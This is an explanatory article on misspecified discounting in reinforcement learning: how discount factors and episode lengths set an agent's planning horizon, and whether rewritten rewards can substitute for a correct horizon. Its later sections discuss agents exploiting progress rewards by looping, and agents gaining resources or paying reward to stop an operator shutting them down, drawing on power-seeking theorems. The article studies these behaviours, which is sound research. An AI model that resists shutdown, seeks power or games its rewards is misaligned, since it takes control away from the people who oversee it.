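# Misspecified discounting: when an AI system plans over a different horizon than its designers intend

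## Reward, discount factor and planning horizon

An AI system has misspecified discounting when it scores outcomes correctly but gives their timing the wrong weight. It may neglect benefits that arrive late, or wait for them when its designers wanted results at once. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts its behaviour to score higher.

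*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop. An agent, the program that makes the decisions, observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward is a number that rates the latest outcome or step, and it doesn't indicate how much timing matters. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one training run of a task, and no reward counts after it ends. Games end on their own, but traffic control and data centre cooling go on indefinitely, so an engineer who trains an agent for them in episodes has to decide when each episode ends.

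An agent that simply took the highest reward on offer at each step would often do badly. Bista's example is a drone that serves users on the ground. If it stays above a dense crowd it collects a high reward now, but its battery is low and the mission may soon fail. If it leaves to recharge, it gives up reward now and may collect more in total. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with a weight on each:

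G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives t steps from now, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. In between, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two. Discounting by a constant factor per step is called exponential discounting, whereas hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and flatter later.

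### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, just as if it counted ten steps in full and ignored the rest. At γ = 0.99 the return is 100. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that tree-search planners usually look 1/(1−γ) steps ahead.

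The effective horizon only roughly describes how the weight is distributed, though. At γ = 0.9 it is ten steps, but about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a more flexible measure, the number of initial steps that hold all but a chosen share ε of the weight. Under a constant discount factor, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up to a whole step. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight.

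| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Worth of a reward of 10, five steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 28.4 | 5.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 58.4 | 7.74 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 298 | 9.51 |

Small changes in the discount factor γ matter most when γ is close to 1. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten steps to the effective horizon, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds eighty. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values information, on tasks that require several observations before a good decision. At γ = 0.9 the two agents behave identically, because discounting removes the value of future observations. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate is higher by 7 percentage points on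 a diagnosis task and 22 on a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs).

### A quick fix or a lasting repair

Suppose an agent maintains a company's server and a fault appears. The agent can either apply a quick fix, for a reward of 6 now, or begin a lasting repair, for a reward of 10 in five steps, but not both. These rewards account for everything the company cares about in each result except the delay.

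At γ = 0.99, the repair is worth 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51, more than the quick fix's 6. At γ = 0.9, with the same rewards, the repair is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, slightly less than the quick fix. The choice flips where γ⁵ = 0.6, at a discount factor of about 0.903. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten steps and the repair is only five steps away, so an agent can neglect outcomes that fall within its effective horizon.

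*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same effect into small artificial environments with a fork. In one, the agent takes the left branch when γ is below 0.5 and the right branch when it is above. In another, the agent takes the left branch when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch in between. This can happen when one option gives a small reward immediately and a large one much later, while the other gives a moderate reward soon. Lengthening an agent's horizon can therefore reverse a choice and then reverse it back, so a designer who sees the same behaviour at two values of γ cannot assume it holds between them.

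### Intended, specified and revealed horizons

In the server example, γ = 0.9 is a mistake if the company wanted lasting repairs. If it wanted the server back at once, even if the result was worse, then γ = 0.99 is the mistake, because customers wait five steps for the repair.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a machine learning system's objective at three levels: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). The same distinction applies to planning horizons. The intended horizon is how far ahead the designers want the system to consider outcomes, and with what weights. The specified horizon is the one they set in training through the discount factor, episode length and timing of feedback. The revealed horizon is the one the trained system's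 choices imply. Discounting is misspecified when the reward is correct but the specified or revealed horizon differs from the intended one.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long worked with part of this distinction. Jiang and colleagues distinguish an evaluation horizon, which belongs to the definition of the problem and fixes how good a policy really is, from a planning horizon, which is a setting in the algorithm. They show that the planning horizon should sometimes be the shorter of the two. An agent that has estimated the workings of its environment from little data makes errors, and long plans give those errors more room to mislead it. Their upper bound on the resulting loss has two parts. One is the price of planning with a discount factor γₚ below the evaluation factor γₑ:

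(γₑ − γₚ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γₚ)) × the largest possible reward

The fraction is the difference between the two effective horizons. With γₑ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.9, it is 100 − 10 = 90. This is a worst case, usually far above the real loss. The other part of the bound grows with γₚ and shrinks with more data, so the best planning horizon lengthens as the agent's model improves. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) finds the same trade-off for agents that learn from recorded demonstrations, and warns that setting the training discount factor too low produces a large discrepancy between training and test.

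So an engineer may be right to lower γ on purpose. But how far to lower it depends on the amount of data, and a setting chosen for an early prototype can remain after the reason for it is gone. Jiang and colleagues also take the evaluation horizon as given. In practice, nobody may have written down the intended horizon, which leaves nothing to compare the setting with.

The discount factor can also be misspecified because it applies per step, and a step has no fixed length. An agent that acts once a minute with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 minutes. If engineers speed it up to one action per second without changing γ, the horizon falls to 100 seconds. Keeping the horizon at 100 minutes would require a γ of about 0.99983.

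When γ is 1, as is usual in language model training, the end of the episode limits how far ahead the agent plans. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats a finite horizon as a discount function that gives full weight to every step up to the last and none after it. Such a horizon shrinks as the end approaches. Suppose the server agent trains in episodes of 20 steps, with no discounting inside them. If a fault occurs at step 12, the reward of 10 for repairing it arrives at step 17, so the agent makes the repair. If the fault occurs at step 17, that reward would arrive at step 22, after the episode has ended, so the agent chooses the quick fix. The agent therefore looks patient early in the episode and impatient late in it, even though the rewards are the same.

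Feedback can also come too soon. A reviewer who scores each job two steps after it began sees a working server if the agent applied the quick fix, and an unfinished job if it began the repair. Training on those scores favours the quick fix at any γ. A reviewer who can foresee the result could correct this bias by awarding the 10 in advance, so the effect depends on how far ahead the reviewer looks as well as when the feedback is collected. Rudner and Toner warn of slow-moving misspecifications that test settings do not expose and that become apparent only over long periods. Their main example is recommendation systems that learn to serve extremist content because it holds attention. This is mostly a case of a badly chosen reward, so it supports the point about feedback only indirectly.

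A system may not learn the intended horizon even if its designers specify it correctly. A trained neural network has a policy that did well on the training tasks, but it need not contain a discount factor anywhere. Suppose every lasting repair in training paid off after two steps instead of five. Any discount factor above 0.775 would then favour the repair, so a policy that in effect discounts at 0.8 would earn exactly the same training rewards as one that discounts at 0.99. The difference would appear only when the system faced a five-step repair, which is worth 3.28 at 0.8 and 9.51 at 0.99. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem, known as underspecification, in which many models can fit the training data equally well but perform very differently outside it.

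A single choice of the five-step repair therefore shows only that the system's implied discount factor is above 0.903. Estimating its revealed horizon precisely requires many choices with different delays and amounts.

### Task time horizon, a measure of ability

The planning horizon is easily confused with the task time horizon, a widely quoted statistic that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes for each model it tests. The task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

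The time horizons METR measures for AI systems have risen fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts the horizons of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

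None of this measures how much weight a model gives to the future. It also doesn't measure how long a model works on its own, since METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A limitations note from METR (2026) adds that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, for reasons such as poor perception, which is different from discounting the future. A model with a task time horizon of a week could still choose a quick fix over a lasting repair every time, and a model that always chose the lasting repair could fail to carry it out.

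The two quantities can be confused when someone infers a horizon from behaviour. Suppose the server agent completes the repair only half the time and earns nothing when it fails, as would a model whose task time horizon equals the length of the repair. The expected value of the repair is then 4.75 at γ = 0.99 and 5 with no discounting, so the quick fix is the better choice either way. An observer who assumed the agent was fully competent would conclude that it discounts heavily, even though it has correctly allowed for its own failures. At γ = 0.99, the repair becomes the better choice only once the success rate passes 63%. Anyone measuring a revealed horizon therefore has to establish first that the system can do what the patient option requires.

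### Where earlier accounts of misspecification put time

Two influential accounts, from 2021 and 2022, classify the ways a designer can misspecify a system. Both predate today's long-running agents, and neither has a category for a misspecified planning horizon.

Kenton and colleagues understood specification broadly, as including the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm. They grouped mistakes under data, training process and distributional shift (a difference between training conditions and conditions of use), and counted a wrong reward as an error in the data. A wrong discount factor fits most naturally under training process, although neither of their examples there concerns discounting. Their main example shows how a correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour. Given the same rewards, Q-learning arrives at a policy that ignores the possibility that a person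 will interrupt the agent, while SARSA does not, so a designer who wanted interruptions ignored but picked SARSA would get the wrong result. Their other example is a question-answering system whose answers can make themselves come true. They said that their list was not necessarily exhaustive. A horizon error would in any case spread across their headings, since the length of an episode belongs to the environment and a failure to generalise from short delays to long ones is distributional shift.

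In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty reward functions for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, then judged the results by the true reward. They distinguished three kinds of fault. In misweighting, the faulty reward covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong, for instance by penalising a car's acceleration too little. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In an error of scope, it measures the right thing over too small a domain, in either time or space. Their only example of a scope error was spatial, a reward that monitored traffic speed only near a merge.

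A horizon error resembles misweighting because it gives early and late rewards the wrong relative importance. In the extreme, it also resembles an error of scope, because it leaves out late outcomes altogether. But all nine of Pan and colleagues' cases alter the reward function, so a horizon error fits their scheme only after someone rewrites it as a faulty reward. That is easy to do for the server agent. Ending the episode three steps after the fault produces the same training signal as a reward function that gives no reward after the third step, and the agent chooses the quick fix in both cases. If every horizon error could be rewritten this way, there would be little reason to treat it as a separate failure.

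## Whether a wrong discount factor differs mathematically from a wrong reward

The server agent's short episode could be mistaken for a faulty reward because nothing else in the example changed. Changing γ while leaving the reward alone can change which policy is best, which suggests that γ is part of the goal and can be wrong on its own. But in any fixed environment, someone who already knows the best policy can write a reward that leads to it under every discount factor, which suggests that the two errors differ only in how they are described. Both mathematical results are correct, but the rewritten reward depends on details of the environment and can fail when those details change.

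### One reward, different best policies

In the fork from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* where the best choice reverses twice as γ increases, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². This is 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 1. It equals 10 at γ ≈ 0.28 and γ ≈ 0.72, so the right branch is best only between those values. An agent with γ = 0.5 counts half of the gain but only a quarter of the loss. If its designers care about both equally, it chooses the wrong branch even though its reward function includes the full loss.

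The same thing can happen in a task that repeats forever. Schneckenreither's *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses an agent that chooses between two errands. The printer loop takes five steps and gives a reward of 5, while the mail loop takes ten steps and gives a reward of 20. In ten steps the agent can do the printer loop twice, for rewards of 5 at steps five and ten, or the mail loop once, for a reward of 20 at step ten. The agent prefers the printer loop when 5γ⁵ + 5γ¹⁰ is more than 20γ¹⁰, which is true when γ is below about 0.803. An agent with γ = 0.8 therefore averages a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs, when it could average 2.

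Discounting can even keep a planner from ever reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The robot minimises cost instead of maximising reward, and a step from position x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal therefore costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also stay at position 0 by pushing against the end of the line, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, staying there forever has infinite cost. With discounting, it costs 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, while the walk costs 11.43, so the optimal policy is to stay at 0 forever. The walk has the lower cost only above γ ≈ 0.916, an effective horizon of about twelve steps, although the goal is five steps away.

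Georgiev and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can reach the goal but can also go round in a loop, some combination of step costs and discount factor makes looping forever the optimal policy. The failure is therefore possible in almost any planning problem, but the proof doesn't show how often it occurs with realistic costs.

Auditing the rewards or costs in these three examples would reveal no mistake. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) note that researchers traditionally counted γ as part of the problem, but began to treat it as an adjustable setting because deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable when the effective horizon is long. On their account, an engineer who lowers γ to stabilise training also changes the task, and may get an agent that does badly on the original one.

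### A reward that works under every discount factor

Tessler and Mannor's remedy also supports the opposite view, that the fault may lie in the reward, because a new reward can correct the behaviour. They prove that some substitute reward makes a short-horizon planner behave optimally on the original long-horizon task. In simulated control tasks, agents that learned such substitutes improved their long-horizon returns while still planning over short horizons.

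The clearest construction of this kind uses the optimal advantage, a measure of how much an action loses compared with the best one available. It takes three definitions, all at the intended discount factor:

- V*(s) is the largest expected return available from state s.
- Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
- A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage.

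V* is the largest Q* value in a state, so A* is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

Now suppose an engineer discards the original reward, pays the agent A* instead, and gives it some other discount factor γ′. No step pays more than 0, so no return can be more than 0. An agent that takes the best action every time receives 0 at every step, so the best possible return from any state is exactly 0. The value of taking action a and then acting optimally is therefore

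A*(s,a) + γ′ × 0 = A*(s,a)

The new discount factor multiplies zero, so its value doesn't change which actions are best for the agent. Those are the actions where A* is zero, and they are also the best actions under the original reward and the intended discount factor.

For the server agent at γ = 0.99, A* is 6 − 9.51 = −3.51 for the quick fix and 0 for starting the repair. An agent that receives A* as its reward therefore chooses the repair even with γ′ = 0.

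Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved this result in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), while studying how developers fine-tune language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and a model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers usually treat the learned function as a reward, but Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how far each output falls short of the best decision, in which case the function approximates A*.

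In the chatbot training that Knox and colleagues examined, developers optimised each reply as if the conversation ended with it, which amounts to γ = 0 from one turn to the next. This is an extreme horizon error if the learned function is a reward, since the conversation continues after each reply, but it does no harm if the function is the optimal advantage. In earlier work by the same researchers, the advantage account fitted a set of human preferences better than the reward account did. But raters can only allow for later turns that they foresee, so this defence of γ = 0 is weakest for consequences that nobody predicts when comparing replies.

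The engineer still has to choose a horizon under this construction, because calculating A* requires first solving the problem at the intended discount factor. A mistake at that step would carry over into the new reward, and changing γ′ afterwards would not correct it.

### Testing a rewritten reward on new delays

A simpler patch shows where the imitation fails. At γ = 0.9, raising the reward for the server agent's five-step repair from 10 to 10.2 increases its value from 5.90 to 6.02. This exceeds the quick fix's value of 6, so the agent again makes the intended choice. Suppose the agent then meets a fault whose repair takes ten steps.

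| Steps until the repair pays off | γ = 0.99, reward 10 (intended) | γ = 0.9, reward 10 | γ = 0.9, reward 10.2 | γ = 0.9, reward 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.51 | 5.90 | 6.02 | 10.22 |
| 10 | 9.04 | 3.49 | 3.56 | 6.03 |
| 20 | 8.18 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
| 60 | 5.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The quick fix is worth 6 in every row, so the patched agent goes back to choosing it at ten steps, where it values the repair at only 3.56. Correcting γ to 0.99 gives the intended choice in every row, including the last, where the repair takes so long that the quick fix is better. With a reward of 17.3 for the repair, the agent would choose the ten-step repair but not the twenty-step one. It would also overvalue short repairs. A one-step repair has an intended value of 9.9, so it should lose to another job worth 12 now, but the agent would value the repair at 15.6 and choose it.

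An exact imitation needs a different reward for each delay. Since 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, the engineer would have to multiply the reward by 1.1 for every step the repair takes, giving 16.1 at five steps and 25.9 at ten. This works, but the reward then combines the value of the repair with a correction for timing, so the engineer has specified a discount factor inside the reward function.

Another patch avoids this by raising every reward to the power 10.48 (the logarithm of 0.9 divided by the logarithm of 0.99). The repair is then worth about 212 times as much as the quick fix, instead of 1.67 times. An agent with γ = 0.9 now chooses the repair at delays of up to 50 steps and the quick fix beyond that, as the designers intended. This works for any choice between two single, certain rewards. Different combinations of reward and γ can therefore produce the same choices, which creates an ambiguity for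 people who try to infer a reward from such choices while assuming the wrong γ.

But the stretched reward corrects the agent's mistake about time only by making it take too much risk when outcomes are uncertain. The agent now attempts a five-step repair at any success rate above 0.8%, whereas the intended reward and discount factor require 63%.

The advantage reward also fails when delays change, in this case by making the agent too patient. Suppose an engineer calculates A* for the five-step repair and keeps using it after repairs begin to take 60 steps. The quick fix is now the better choice, but the agent starts the repair because the reward is still 0 for the repair and −3.49 for the quick fix. No value of γ′ changes this, because the reward was calculated for the five-step delay and already favors the repair.

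Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this weakness in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They called the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward, because its value for each action depends on what was optimal in the training environment. They used demonstrations to learn two versions of a reward, one that depended only on the state and one that depended on both the state and the action. They then changed the environment and trained a new agent on each version.

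In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour after the change. The version that also used actions recovered something like the advantage, and its agents did only slightly better than chance. Fu and colleagues also moved the wall in a maze, and agents trained on the action-dependent reward kept trying the old, now blocked route. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, it learned to crawl on the other two using the state-only reward. It scored 130, against 316 when trained on the true reward, while the alternative methods failed to move it forward. These experiments show that advantage-like rewards transfer badly, but they did not vary the discount factor, so they only indirectly suggest that a horizon error hidden in such a reward would transfer badly too.

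Even in a fixed environment, the result requires A* to be exactly zero for the best action in every state. A learned approximation has errors, and Knox and colleagues found that they matter most when the agent can return to a state it has already visited. If the approximate values around some loop add up to more than zero, an undiscounted agent that treats these values as rewards can gain without limit by never finishing. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent finishes even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared such agents with ones that took the highest-rated action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and the loop totals predicted which would do better in 73 of those. They expect discounting to weaken the effect, so the choice of γ′ matters again with a learned function.

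### Rewarding intermediate steps

Engineers who can't lengthen an agent's horizon often reward it for intermediate progress. Suppose they keep the server agent at γ = 0.9 and give it 0.5 for each of the five steps it spends on a repair. The repair is now worth 2.05 + 5.90 = 7.95, and the agent chooses it over the quick fix. If the agent could also drag the repair out forever, collecting 0.5 at every step, that would be worth only 5 at γ = 0.9, so it would still finish the job. But if a colleague later corrects γ to 0.99, finishing is worth 11.96 and dragging the repair out is worth 50. The agent then never finishes the repair, because the progress reward is wrong for the corrected horizon.

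Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a very small payment of this kind can lead to the worst possible outcome. Their example has three states:

- The common state pays 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The intermediate state pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The final state pays a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

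The agent should keep moving, which would average 0.97 per step with M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives 1 for the intermediate state, a hundredth of the final reward. Staying there forever yields 1 per step under the faulty reward, slightly more than the 0.99 the agent would average by continuing round the cycle. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest average any policy can reach.

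According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward states that lead towards something valuable are easy to revisit. They cite an earlier study of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent's learned reward gave it credit for getting close to the key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another early experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and it rode in circles around the goal without arriving. These cases come from games and simulations, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for complex environments to future work.

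Their faulty reward mixes the true reward with V*, the value of the state the agent has reached. In their example, a reward equal to V* produces the worst policy, whereas a reward equal to A* preserves the best one. Unlike V*, A* subtracts the value of the agent's previous state, so the agent can't gain by staying somewhere valuable.

A known class of progress rewards has a similar safeguard. Fu and colleagues restate a 1999 theorem in which the reward added at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score attached to states, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. Adding these rewards never changes the best policy, so they can't correct a short horizon. If the server agent's best policy at γ = 0.9 is the quick fix, it is still the quick fix after the engineers add them, although the agent may learn it faster. The theorem doesn't cover added rewards that do change the agent's choice,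 so the engineers have to check for themselves that those rewards create no loop worth exploiting.

### Blackwell optimality

Designers who want an agent to be as patient as possible may not need to choose γ precisely. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. The range of γ splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is the one for the segment that ends at 1. The Blackwell-optimal choice is the lasting repair for the server agent, the mail loop for the printer and mail errands, and the left branch at the fork with two reversals.

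Within the last segment, γ behaves like part of the algorithm. The server agent's best policy is the same at 0.95 as at 0.999, though the choice may affect how fast the agent learns. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same idea for language models, where a Blackwell-optimal policy solves as many problems as possible and does so with the shortest reasoning. But if a company wants its server back at once, the Blackwell-optimal policy is the wrong one, and the discount factor expresses something the company cares about.

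The threshold is also hard to find. For the server agent, it rises from 0.903 when repairs take five steps to 0.950 at ten steps and 0.995 at a hundred, so no fixed γ is high enough for repairs of every length. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that the threshold generally depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the engineer doesn't know beforehand. Most algorithms also become less stable as γ approaches 1.

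Setting γ above the known threshold of a Blackwell-optimal policy doesn't guarantee that solving the problem will return a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal ties with one that is at such a γ, so solving the problem can return either. The paper therefore defines a stricter threshold for the problem as a whole. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends bounds on such thresholds from single decision-makers to two-player games.

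### Average reward as the goal

Naik and colleagues go further and argue that for a large class of problems, discounting doesn't define a goal. These are tasks that never end, called continuing tasks, where the agent uses function approximation, meaning that it stores its policy in a compact form such as a neural network instead of a table with an entry for every state.

Under discounting, a policy is optimal if it has the highest value from every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store an action for each state in a table. A more compact representation usually can't express that policy, and among the policies it can express, there may be no single one that is best from every state. Suppose one policy is worth 10 from state A and 2 from state B, and another is worth 4 from A and 7 from B. Neither is better from both states, and the discount factor doesn't determine which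 to choose.

To rank the policies, someone has to say how much each state matters. Naik and colleagues consider weighting states by how often the agent visits them under the policy in question. If the agent's state follows those long-run frequencies now, it also follows them at the next step and at every later one. The expected reward is then the same number at each step, the policy's average reward, and the weighted discounted value is

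average reward × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = average reward / (1−γ)

The discount factor, γ, rescales every policy's weighted value equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Naik and colleagues conclude that the real objective in continuing tasks is the average reward, and that γ is at most a setting of the algorithm. But common methods such as Q-learning instead choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so γ still changes which policy they find. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps.

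The argument shows that a discount factor is sometimes an incomplete description of a goal, but not that designers are wrong to care about timing. A company could supply the missing weights, for instance by listing how often each kind of fault occurs. Naik and colleagues accept that such fixed weights could be useful in some applications, but regard them as an extension of the usual framework. The argument does not apply to episodic tasks, because the total reward in an episode already ranks every policy.

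Replacing discounting with average reward also builds in a particular way of weighing rewards over time, which the designers may or may not share. Over an unlimited future, a single reward of 6 and a single reward of 10 both average to zero, so for a one-off fault average reward ranks the quick fix and the lasting repair equally. Schneckenreither gives a recurring example, in which the rewards in one loop repeat as 2, 0 and those in another as 0, 2. Both loops average 1 per step, so average reward ranks them equally, while Blackwell optimality ranks the loop that starts with 2 higher.

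### Discounting derived from preferences

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, began with what a rational designer could prefer and asked what form of discounting follows. He assumed seven axioms. Four are the standard conditions under which a person's preferences between gambles can be summarised by expected utility. The others require:

- indifference between plans that lead to the same behaviour
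- consistency between a plan made before an action and the preference after it
- a diminishing influence for the very distant future.

He derived a rule from these in which the utility of an action is its immediate reward plus a discount multiplied by the expected utility of what follows. The discount can vary with the state and the action, and can be more than 1 for some of them, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

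Some earlier economists had derived almost the same rule but ruled out discounts above 1, reasoning that an agent could repeat the same action forever and build up unlimited utility. Pitis replied that such a sequence may be impossible. A chess player can't make the same opening move over and over, so there is no need for a preference about doing so.

Pitis's main example is a walker on a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, who can jump down but never climb back. Walking the high path forever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to several mixed routes. He shows that no model with one state per path and a constant discount factor can reproduce all these utilities, even though the preferences satisfy all seven axioms. At γ = 0.9, a model that fits the best routes gives the high path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their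 order.

On this view, how much the future matters is part of what the designers want, so a wrong discount misdescribes their preferences just as a wrong reward does. But the axioms only permit a variable discount; they don't require one. Pitis also chose the cliff utilities to make the point, so the example doesn't show how often real designers have such preferences.

But Pitis also proves that for any constant γ below 1, some reward function makes the optimal policy and its value match the designers' preferences exactly. For the server agent at γ = 0.9, the new reward would give between 0.86 and 0.90 for each step of the repair and then the usual 10. This brings the discounted total to 9.51, its intended value at γ = 0.99.

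But the match covers only the best policy, and Pitis warns that the order of worse policies may be reversed. The advantage reward has the same limitation. Suppose one policy makes a mistake now with an A* of −1, and another makes a mistake five steps later with an A* of −3. At the intended γ of 0.99, the later mistake counts as a loss of 2.85, so the first policy is better. An agent that plans with γ′ = 0.5 counts it as a loss of only 0.09 and prefers the second. Trained agents rarely reach the best policy, and until they do, a policy change that scores higher under the rewritten reward can make the behaviour worse by the designers' standard.

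## Theoretical arguments on whether short horizons make AI safer

Designers might shorten an agent's horizon to discourage plans that take a long time to pay off. Gaining resources or influence usually requires a sacrifice at first and brings benefits later. Suppose an agent can give up 20 units of reward now to get extra computers that bring in a reward of 1 per step from step 10 onwards, forever. Those later rewards are worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ), which is about 90 at γ = 0.99 and 3.5 at γ = 0.9, so the agent gets the computers only in the first case. The choice changes at γ ≈ 0.965, an effective horizon of about 29 steps.

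Discounting makes such investments less attractive but doesn't rule them out. The agent with γ = 0.9 would buy the computers if they brought in 6 per step. It would also act to stay switched on if doing so took little reward and soon brought in more. Suppose an operator is about to shut it down, and it can give up 1 unit of reward to prevent this and earn 1 per step from the next step on. Staying on is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 and more than the 1 given up at any γ above 0.5. A short horizon therefore discourages slow ways of gaining power far more than quick ones. The end of an episode is a stricter limit, since no later reward counts.

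### Power-seeking at different discount factors

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what an optimal agent would do under most reward functions, without assuming any particular one. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate the power of a state s, they take a range of reward functions, find the best return available from s under each, and average the results:

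power(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

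In their main example, an agent can move into a left room, a right room, or shutdown, which is permanent. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them. Every route through the left room has a counterpart in the right room, but the reverse isn't true. If some reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right the better choice. So at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left.

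The swap doesn't depend on γ, so the result holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1, and a short horizon doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open. But the theorem gives the direction of the majority, not its size. In this example, if rewards are random, the majority shrinks to an even split as γ falls to 0. The theorem also requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, a condition Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.

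Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown applies more widely, but they prove it only for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. That average depends on where the agent ends up, and shutdown is only one of the places it could stay. If there are 100 such places and rewards are random, shutdown is the best under one reward function in 100. In the video game Pac-Man, where losing is a form of shutdown, the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive. They conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

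The three-move example shows how much a shorter horizon could help. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next three states, so with random rewards it prefers shutdown a third of the time, compared with about 24% at γ = 1. If the two rooms instead led to 99 places where the agent could stay, it would prefer shutdown only 1% of the time at γ = 1, but still a third of the time at γ = 0. The horizon therefore matters most in environments with many distant options. Even at γ = 0, however, the agent avoids shutdown for two thirds of reward functions.

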